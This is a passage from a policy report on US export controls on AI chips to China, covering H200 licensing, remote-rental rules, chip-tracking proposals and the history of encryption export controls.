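| American customers face no delay, and no factory capacity moves from their orders to China's | Order and production data | United States and Taiwan |
| The chip performs as described | Certificate from an independent laboratory | United States |
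| No military, weapons or blacklisted users | Confirmation | China |
| The buyer screens remote customers | The buyer's procedures and a list of remote users | China |
| Trained models stay with disclosed users | The buyer's assurance | China |
| The site is physically secure | Description of the site | China |

The conditions at the top of the table concern the sale, and BIS can check most of them before the chips leave. The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in the deal. It may test a sample from each shipment. Its certificate confirms that the chip is no faster than the exporter said, but doesn't cover how the buyer will use it.

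The conditions at the bottom are rules on use in the full sense, and for these BIS depends on what the buyer tells the exporter. The ban on military use covers nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, military intelligence, and organisations on the Entity List. It also applies to renting the chips. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", but American officials can visit a Chinese site only with the cooperation of China's commerce ministry.

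One condition bars buyers that rent out computing power from transferring the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s, since anyone, including the Chinese army, could download it. To enforce this, BIS would have to know which chips Alibaba had used for which model. Alibaba also owns many other chips, so it could easily claim to have trained a published model on those.

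The tariff is separate from the licence but works together with it. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips shipped directly to China would not pass through the United States. But the more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States, and the laboratory test must take place there. The chips therefore have to enter the country first, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they do, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, an objection that critics had raised to the 15% arrangement for the H20. A tariff on imports appears to avoid that prohibition. The tariff reduces demand a little by raising the price, but it also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales.

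### Working through the volume cap

The summary of the January rule describes the cap in terms of shipments, while its legal text uses TPP:

most TPP that may go to China = 0.5 × TPP of the same chip shipped to US customers for use in the United States

The count starts when the chip first went on sale to American customers and ends on the date of the application. Suppose NVIDIA has shipped one million H200s to American customers. At a TPP of 15,832 each, those chips total about 15.8 billion. NVIDIA may send China half of that, about 7.9 billion, or 500,000 chips. If both countries get the same version, the TPP of each chip cancels out.

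If American customers then buy another 100,000 H200s, the allowance rises by 50,000. But they are increasingly buying newer chips, so the allowance for older chips will eventually stop growing. China's allowance of H200s is large because Americans once bought so many, and that number has little to do with how many would be safe to sell.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), four of the approvals were for 75,000 AMD chips each. Under the cap, AMD could ship all 300,000 only if it had sold at least 600,000 of the same chip in the United States. If the other 579,000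 were all H200s, NVIDIA would need to have sold about 1.16 million H200s in the United States to ship them all. A company can hold licences for more chips than the cap lets it ship, so these figures do not prove that American sales were that high.

If all 879,000 chips had arrived, they would have increased China's stock of AI chips by more than 40%. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and AMD's chip as slightly more. By the earlier formula for delay, with effective compute growing fiftyfold a year and the American stock held constant, the increase would have shortened China's lag by about five weeks. The larger effect would have been on use, because Chinese companies could have served roughly 40% more requests with the same models.

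### Who received approval

The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of them on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Together they accounted for 272,000 of the chips, or 31%, according to figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review".

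The approvals did not necessarily break the rule, because the January conditions use the export regulations' definition of "military end user", and a company can be on the Pentagon's list without meeting it. Still, the Pentagon was calling these companies military while another part of the government accepted confirmations that their chips would have no military use. Both descriptions could be true of a firm as large as Tencent, and this difficulty led the government to ban sales to all of China in 2022.

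Some smaller buyers raise more basic doubts. New York Times reporters went to the registered Beijing address of New Matrix, a 17-month-old firm that BIS had cleared to build H200s into servers, and found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling (Times of AI, *NYT*, 2026). Corporate records connected two of the firm's owners to Wise Road, an investment firm that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2024. A second approved firm, Maginfra, also seemed to have an unused office, and analysts linked it to the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

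An empty office does not prove diversion. BIS replied that it reviews every application for security risks and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. But the customer checks depend on information from the buyer, and in these cases visitors to the address found reasons for doubt that apparently did not show up in the paperwork. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

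### Why so few chips reached China

Few of the approved chips seem to have been delivered. A Commerce Department official told Congress in February 2026 that NVIDIA had not yet sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The licence tables, dated 11 May, still list the approvals as "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler said that shipments had begun but were "very few". NVIDIA then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of the $107.6 billion it earned from data centres that quarter. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced on 17 November that the shipments had stopped but did not say why.

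Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" and explained that China was trying to develop its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Bessent was right that Beijing wants to build up Chinese chipmakers, but "orders" is misleading because Chinese companies wanted far more chips than their government would let in. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Unofficial sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, which indicates that buyers still wanted them.

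The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's $2.4 billion in sales. If those sales covered all of the chips, each would have cost $4,000, but the server prices imply that an H200 cost nearly ten times as much even before the increase. Either NVIDIA had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sales, or the sources overestimated its size.

From August, Beijing issued its own import licences for H200 chips case by case, and each company had to keep most of its US allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Chinese officials had told companies that they could buy a limited number for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. For running finished models, officials wanted them to use Chinese processors first. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each.

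China thus used the American chips where its own were weakest and kept much of the remaining market for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. IFP expected this, and it weakens Krishnan's case for exports. The rationing also means that the H200 conditions have barely been tested. BIS has approved many buyers, but only a small share of the chips has been in use, and for a few months at most.

### Dependence on chips and on models

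The case for selling AI chips to China assumes that buyers come to depend on American technology, above all on CUDA. Beijing's restrictions on the chips are good evidence that this dependence is real, because Beijing would have less reason to keep useful chips out if it saw no risk in depending on them.

The reply that a sold chip can run any model is also correct, and it is especially strong in China, where Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu develop their own models and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs. An H200 sold there is therefore likely to train or run a competitor to American models. The buyer does not rely on an American company for its model, although it still depends on NVIDIA for its next chip.

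That leaves Washington with the threat to refuse the next sale. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei does not plan to have a chip that matches the H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest, so the threat should be strongest now and weaken as Huawei improves. But Chinese buyers have less to lose because Beijing already keeps imports small and has made sure that its companies do not rely on H200s for most of their work.

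### Limiting the total instead of the chip

Most US chip controls limit how good each chip may be. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment, has instead proposed limiting the total computing power China can buy.

Limiting the quality of each chip doesn't limit how many a buyer can get, as a recent order shows. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards by October 2026, according to AsiaOne. These cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion, nearly fifteen times the licensed sales to China that NVIDIA reported the following month. If each card had the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H20, three million of them would have the combined TPP of about 450,000 H100s. They would be less useful than H100s for training a large model, but they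 could run models for a great many users.

Under a limit on the total, BIS would set an annual budget for China in TPP and subtract the TPP of every AI chip sold. One H200 would use about as much of the budget as seven H20s, so NVIDIA would gain nothing by designing a chip to fit just under a threshold. Officials could also set the budget as a share of American computing power, which they can't do with the H200 cap because it applies to one product at a time. They could count sales without finding out what any buyer was computing.

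The government would have to license many ordinary graphics cards, including ones that gamers buy, and decide which companies got a share of the budget. It would also have to estimate how much computing power China obtains through smuggling and by renting abroad, because a budget that ignored these sources would let China have far more than it appeared to allow.

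## Controls on renting computing power abroad

A Chinese company barred from importing the best American AI chips can still rent time on them in another country. It sends its data and programs to a data centre in Malaysia, for instance, and gets the trained model back over the network without moving the chips. For four years after the October 2022 ban, American law did not stop such ordinary commercial rentals, because it controlled where chips went and who received them. Since 19 November 2026, whether a seller needs a licence to ship chips to a data centre in Japan has also depended on who will rent them there.

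### Why renting was outside the controls

In 2009 BIS advised that a company providing computing power over a network is not exporting anything. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau repeated this view in 2014 and reasoned similarly about software, so a foreign customer could use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it.

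In May 2025, BIS warned data-centre companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer from an arms-embargoed country would use the chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial customers could still rent computing power.

The bureau's May 2026 guidance confirmed that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. This was useful because, as Morrison Foerster notes, dropping the AI Diffusion Rule had left companies unsure which parts of earlier guidance still applied. Under the guidance, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur needed a licence to buy H200s but could still rent them from a Malaysian company without one.

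One argument for leaving that gap open is that the owner of a rented chip can disconnect the customer, which no one can do with a chip in a Chinese data centre. Another is that the rent goes to a company that the United States can pressure. However, disconnecting a customer does not take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded, so it limits the running of models better than their training.

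### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. American authorities are investigating whether it also sent chips to China. Renting out the computing power was legal at the time, but shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been a crime.

The Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. That month, Commerce agents and Singapore police checked Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who had led the company. The Justice Department then took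 over the criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia.

The larger claims come from the press. *The Man Nvidia Couldn't Let Go* (Global Rift, 2026) recounts that The Wall Street Journal saw records indicating that Megaspeed had arranged to send almost $12 billion worth of NVIDIA's best chips to companies in China between March 2024 and June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026), a commentary hostile to the chipmaker, cites a Bloomberg analysis of customs records that found at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware, about 136,000 chips, going to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. It also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba's Singapore arm had lent the subsidiary money. A loan would be consistent with either smuggling or a customer paying in advance for computing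 power it meant to rent.

The customs figures imply a price of about $34,000 a chip. At that price, $12 billion would buy about 355,000 chips, three-quarters of the number that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The range of Epoch AI's estimate is wide enough that one company could account for that share, but a claim that large needs better evidence than records that only journalists have described. The investigation was still open at the end of November.

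Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive on 12 November, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang (no relation), and the board reinstated him eleven days later. On 1 December he testified before two House committees. *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee majority's account, reports that he could not recall how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company. This time he did not deny that smuggling occurs.

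A rental company and a smuggler can look much the same from outside, because both bring large numbers of chips into Malaysia and have Chinese customers. Somebody has to check that the chips are still in Malaysia to tell the two apart.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025. It would extend export controls to remote access, so that the Commerce Department could require a licence for letting a foreign customer use a chip over a network. Lawler told Congress that without this power, cloud computing gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. The House has passed the bill, according to ABC News, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

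The administration acted first, using its existing powers to issue a rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, but bureau officials attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict NVIDIA's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

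The controls would be harder to undo if Congress passed the act, because only Congress can repeal a statute. A later administration can drop a rule on its own, as the current one did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

### How the November rule reaches a rental

The rule controls the chips themselves and does not treat renting out computing power as an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to serve companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau above the threshold of 12 million TPP. US export law counts awareness of a high probability of such use as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the licence requirement by deliberately not asking.

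The rule covers chips already abroad by treating some changes in their use as in-country transfers. Under US export regulations, a change in who uses an item, or what it is used for, can need a licence even if the item stays in the same building. When a data centre takes on such customers after buying its chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a licence.

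| How a Chinese company gets restricted chips or their use | Licence needed before 19 November 2026? | Licence needed since? |
|---|---|---|
| Imports the chips into China | Yes | Yes |
| Buys them for a subsidiary in Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Rents more than 12 million TPP from a Japanese company | No | Yes |
| Rents less than that from a Japanese company | No | No |
| Rents any amount in Japan for a commercial recommender system | No | No |
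| Rents chips located in the United States | No | Apparently not |

The last row follows from the rule's scope, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. A chip that an American cloud company installs in Virginia has not been through any of these. Wiley Rein writes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act could also cover the Virginia chip, because it would control remote access rather than shipment.

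BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, but presumes denial for direct sales of the most advanced chips to China. The milder policy makes some sense if officials value a data centre owner's ability to disconnect a customer. It also gives officials wide discretion, so owners cannot tell from the policy in advance which Chinese customers they may keep.

### What the threshold allows

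Exceeding the threshold takes 758 NVIDIA H200s, about 2,400 older A100s or about 330 newer B200s. Because the threshold is based on performance, the permitted number of chips falls with each generation.

Ninety-five standard servers hold 760 H200s and draw about one megawatt, a small fraction of what a large AI data centre uses. DeepSeek did its final training run for V3 on H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. That run would take about five months on 758 H200s. A Chinese company could therefore reproduce a leading model of late 2024 without crossing the threshold, but it could not approach the scale of 2026 training runs.

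Renting a little computing power in each of many places could avoid the threshold, so the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two halls in Johor that train one model together would count as one, but ten unrelated companies in ten cities, each renting out 750 H200s, might not. Their 7,500 chips would be poorly suited to a single training run, since intermediate results would have to travel over slow connections between cities. They could serve a finished model to the public quite well, because each request needs only a few chips in one place.

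Counting linked sites closes the loophole that buyers of supercomputers used in the 1990s. But nobody can tell by looking at two data centres whether they share a workload, so the rule depends on operators reporting it or on investigators having access to their records.

### Existing customers and five more countries

Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". BIS can refuse them future shipments, but punishing them for past rentals would be hard to defend because it had told companies for years that remote access was outside its rules. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge. The public may comment until 19 January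 2027.

Many foreign-made goods are exempt from US export rules if American parts make up a small enough share of their value. The new rule also closes this loophole for restricted American chips, which stay restricted inside a foreign server, whatever their share of its value, if someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will rent the chips. American companies operating there are exempt from it if the exporter reports the shipments to BIS, but the end-use control still applies to them. An American cloud company therefore doesn't need a licence to bring chips into Malaysia to serve Malaysian banks, but it does need one if it plans to rent a thousand H200s to a Chinese developer.

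The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened governments that tolerate evasion, saying the Commerce Department would consider restricting imports from them or requiring licences for more of their purchases. The threat puts pressure on states that may not have broken any American rule themselves. Malaysia and Singapore could respond by policing their data centres more strictly, but the United States risks a quarrel with friendly governments like the one it had over the Soviet gas pipeline.

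Front companies remain the simplest way to evade the control. It depends on where a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent are located, so a Chinese developer could rent through a Singaporean company that it controls informally. The rule requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership by people in arms-embargoed countries.

### Checking that rented chips run only a recommender

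A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or goods to show a user. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems because the bureau believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption benefits companies such as ByteDance, whose video apps depend on these systems. But ByteDance and Alibaba also develop large language models, and the same chips can be used for both.

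Recommenders used to be fairly easy to distinguish from language model training. A traditional recommender stores huge tables of numbers describing users and items. It looks up a few entries for each request and does little arithmetic with them, so it uses memory heavily and often leaves the processors idle. Training a language model keeps the processors near their limit for weeks and produces regular bursts of traffic as the chips exchange results. An operator who meters power and network use could tell these patterns apart, and the monitoring software that Ansari describes works on this principle.

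The difference between recommenders and language models is shrinking. In 2024 engineers at Meta described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters whose design closely resembled that of a language model. Training such a system would look much like training a chatbot to an outside observer. Even a customer running a traditional recommender could use the rented chips for other work as well. If a Chinese company rented 10,000 H200s for a recommender and used them for something else a tenth of the time, perhaps at night when fewer people are watching videos, the other work would get the equivalent of 1,000 H200s running continuously, which is above the threshold.

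An auditor could compare the number of chips a company rents with the number of people using its service. A company that rents 10,000 chips to recommend products to a few thousand shoppers is plainly using them for something else. An auditor would catch only crude lies this way, though, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can justify renting many chips.

Inspectors could be more certain if they examined the program and its data. But the customer would then have to show an American regulator, or a foreign competitor that owns the data centre, how its most valuable product works. Vaynman and Volpe identified this difficulty for widely used technologies. BIS will probably rely on the customer's declaration, some financial and traffic records, and the threat of losing access if a whistle-blower comes forward. That may deter a large company with much to lose, but it is weak protection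 against a small one set up to evade the controls.

### Finding a chip by the speed of light

Many proposals would make the chip itself provide some of the evidence. The simplest asks only where it is. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time limits how far away the chip can be:

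greatest possible distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's answer 2 milliseconds after sending a query, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. Real answers take longer than these minimum times because signals in optical cables travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the shortest route. Several landmarks in different directions can narrow the area where the chip could be.

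A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. A slow reply may mean only that the network is congested. If no reply comes, the chip may be broken, switched off or in China.

A smuggler could not defeat the location check by leaving a relay in Johor that forwards the landmark's request to a chip in China, because the extra journey would take too long. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another computer in Johor. Chip designers try to prevent this, but the smuggler has physical access to the chip and as much time as needed. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted comparable keys from Intel server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Large AI projects need thousands of chips, though, and breaking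 the protection on that many is much harder than breaking it on one.

Location checks would help with only one part of the Megaspeed case, the possible movement of chips out of Malaysia. If chips that NVIDIA sold for use there stopped responding from the country, investigators would know within days rather than after a year of comparing documents. The checks would not detect a company in Beijing renting chips in Johor, because those chips would still be in their approved location.

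### Chips that report what they compute

Inspectors could check how chips are used only if the hardware recorded something about the work. Some server chips can already produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software they loaded. The chip computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it with its secret key. An inspector who has approved a particular recommender could compare its hash with the one the chip signed.

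A matching hash proves that the chip loaded the approved program, but someone has to examine the program first to learn what it is for. Engineers constantly update recommender systems, and each update changes the hash, so every new version has to be examined. A flexible program could pass the examination and then do different work depending on the data it receives.

In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious scheme for checking large training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a hash of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would record the data and settings used in training. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for them. They could repeat short stretches of the training from the developer's record and check whether the resulting weights had the same hashes.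 A developer that had trained a secret model would be unable to account for the hashes from that training.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a secret run and the inspectors pick n at random, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips are involved, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The same chance requires a sample of 299 if only one chip in a hundred is involved. Both samples are small for a data centre with 10,000 chips, but the calculation holds only if inspectors know where all the chips are and nobody has tampered with the logs. Location checks could help with the first condition, which is one reason to combine them with sampling.

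The scheme suits training better than everyday use, where a chip may run the same unchanged weights for months. It could show that a rented cluster had trained a language model instead of a recommender, but it would reveal much less about whether a finished model was answering customers' questions or helping an army choose targets. None of this exists at scale, and on the timetable Ansari cites, the November rule will have to work without it for its first few years.

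### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where their chips are. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported or transferred abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to let people reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

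That wording leaves Commerce a wide choice. Timed signals, periodic inspections and company statements would all qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a buyer who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive. The criticism is fair, and company statements look even weaker than inspections. CoCom's members also collected signed declarations, but the milling machines still reached Leningrad with complete paperwork. The bill accepts only techniques that are already feasible, so it also does not force manufacturers to invent the workload checks that a control on renting would need.

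In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's own representatives had been more confident in technical discussions. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account. The evidence is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but it is believable because the physics of timed signals is simple.

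The act had not become law by early December 2026. Supporters were trying to attach it, with two other chip bills, to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), two House chairmen called for export control legislation before the end of the year.

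### Objections to controls inside the chip

David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that any hidden control in a chip is a weakness that hackers will find. The danger is greatest for a remote off switch, because someone who learned to trigger it could shut down hospitals, banks and power companies that use the same model of chip. Supporters of tracking reply that a location check needs no off switch. The chip only signs a number, which chips with attestation can already do, and a flaw in that function would let a smuggler fake a location but not let anyone stop the chip. This answers Reber's objection for location checks, but not for proposals in which a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new digital permit, since those need some form of off switch to be useful.

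Foreign buyers may also refuse hardware that the US government can track. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, and mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking. NVIDIA denied that the chip had any back doors. Beijing already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so the complaint may have been partly a pretext. Buyers in other countries have few alternatives while Huawei cannot meet demand in China, and they may prefer a tracked chip they can get quickly to an untracked one that takes months to license. They could switch once another supplier has chips to offer, as drone buyers did.

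The most lasting objection to these tools is the power they would give the state. A record of where every advanced chip is reveals little that sellers don't already know. A system that approves programs before they run would be more dangerous, because the government that keeps the list of approved programs could use it against journalists, foreign competitors or political opponents. Designers can reduce the danger by letting the chip's owner hold the logs and showing inspectors only hashes. Courts could also limit who may ask to see more.

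Those safeguards would have to survive political pressure. CoCom's members kept to a fairly narrow list in the 1960s, but by the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling even ordinary personal computers. Under the November rule, officials already have to decide which commercial programs are harmless enough to run without permission, and so far they have exempted one kind.

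## Export law applied to software, from encryption to Anthropic's models

Software is harder to control with export law than chips are, because people can copy a program for almost nothing or use it over a network without receiving a copy. The US government tightly restricted exports of encryption software until 2000, and in June 2026 it restricted two AI models from the American company Anthropic. The encryption controls broke down largely because copies of the programs were already abroad. Anthropic gave its customers access to its models but no copies, so one letter to the company was enough to get them taken offline worldwide within hours.

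### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. Until the end of 1996, US law classed most encryption products as munitions, along with missiles and tanks. The State Department licensed encryption exports on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and did not want its targets to have strong encryption. Inside the United States, companies could sell encryption of any strength.

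Officials set the limit by key length. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and an attacker with no better method has to try the possible keys one after another:

number of possible keys = 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of bits in the key, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. From 1992 the State Department quickly approved mass-market products with 40-bit keys for export but refused most products with longer keys.

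| Key length | Possible keys | Time to find the key by trying them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 3.5 hours on about 250 university computers (1997) |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 56 hours on a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 (1998) |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁰ years at the speed of the 1998 machine |

The 1998 machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about twelve seconds. The 40-bit limit therefore gave foreign customers encryption that would keep out a casual snoop, but a government could break it, and by the late 1990s so could a determined student. Netscape offered its web browser in two versions, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. Some companies sold only the weak version, even in the United States, to avoid maintaining two.

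The rules also treated the same text differently depending on what it was stored on. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about a cryptography textbook that printed the source code, the text programmers write, of several encryption programs. Officials let the book leave the country but required a licence for a disk with the same code. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a later version of PGP and rebuilt the working program without breaking any export rule.

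### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise in which manufacturers would build an NSA-designed chip called Clipper into telephones. Its encryption used 80-bit keys and was far stronger than that of the software companies could export, and officials promised to allow the chip's export. In return, the government would be able to decrypt any conversation the chip encrypted.

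Each chip contained a permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. The two telephones agreed on a temporary key for each call. The chip encrypted this key with its permanent one and sent the result with the call, in a block of data called the law enforcement access field. Police with a wiretap order could record the call, collect both halves of the permanent key, and use it to recover the temporary key and then the conversation.

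A receiving chip would not work unless the access field passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could get strong encryption that the police could not unlock by generating random fields until one passed. About one in 65,536 would pass, and finding one took roughly 42 minutes.

Few people bought Clipper telephones, even before anyone could exploit the flaw. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys the US government held, and criminals could choose another product. Clipper was in effect a rule on use built into hardware. It let anyone have strong encryption on condition that the police could listen with a warrant, and buyers who had other ways to encrypt rejected that condition.

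### The National Research Council and the Bernstein case

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the dispute. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had security clearances and received secret briefings. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, because it protected banks, companies and public infrastructure from spies and thieves. It also concluded that the public could debate the main issues without the secret material, which undercut officials' claim that critics would agree with them if they knew what the NSA knew.

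The committee recommended relaxing export controls step by step rather than ending them, starting with easy export of products with 56-bit keys. It also wanted the government to test key-holding schemes like Clipper's on its own communications before promoting them to others. At the end of 1996 the administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. It allowed 56-bit exports, but at first only for companies that promised to develop products that let the government recover the keys. It dropped that condition in late 1998, months after the machine in the table had shown that 56-bit keys were no longer long enough.

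Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued in 1995, arguing that the export controls restricted speech. He had written an encryption program, and the State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish its source code. The government argued that it was controlling the code's ability to make a computer encrypt data, not any ideas the code expressed. Bernstein replied that programmers use source code to explain methods to each other, much as mathematicians use equations.

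A federal judge agreed with him in 1996, and so did two of three appeal judges in May 1999. They objected mainly to the procedure, because officials could refuse a licence without clear standards or a firm deadline, and the applicant could not challenge the refusal in court. The full appeal court withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The ruling therefore never became a binding precedent, although another appeal court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

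### Why the controls ended

The administration announced in September 1999 that it would drop most of the limits, and the new rule took effect in January 2000. Companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Programmers could publish encryption source code online if they told the government where to find it. Embargoes remained on a few countries, including Iran and North Korea.

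*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes the collapse of the controls to the spread of knowledge through academic publication and open-source software, and to growing pressure from industry. It relies on a history by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau. Diffie helped invent modern cryptography and campaigned against the controls, so their history is partly a participant's account. Steven Levy's *Crypto* (2001) gives more of the credit to the researchers and activists who built and distributed the software.

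The government faced other pressures to loosen the controls at the same time. It had just lost the Bernstein appeal, a majority of the House had sponsored a bill to do so, and researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. Online shopping had also given ordinary companies a reason to want strong encryption. The timing fits all these explanations, so it does not show which mattered most.

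Woodward and Rogoyski write that the controls failed, and they did fail to keep strong encryption from capable adversaries, since anyone who cared enough could download PGP. But most people use whatever comes with their software, and for most of the 1990s that was a 40-bit key or no encryption. The controls probably made the NSA's bulk collection easier for several years and did little against the spies and terrorists whom officials cited in public.

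The export rules on encryption also left a lasting weakness in the internet. In 2015, fifteen years after the policy ended, researchers found that roughly a third of secure websites still accepted the weakened keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. American websites were among those at risk.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

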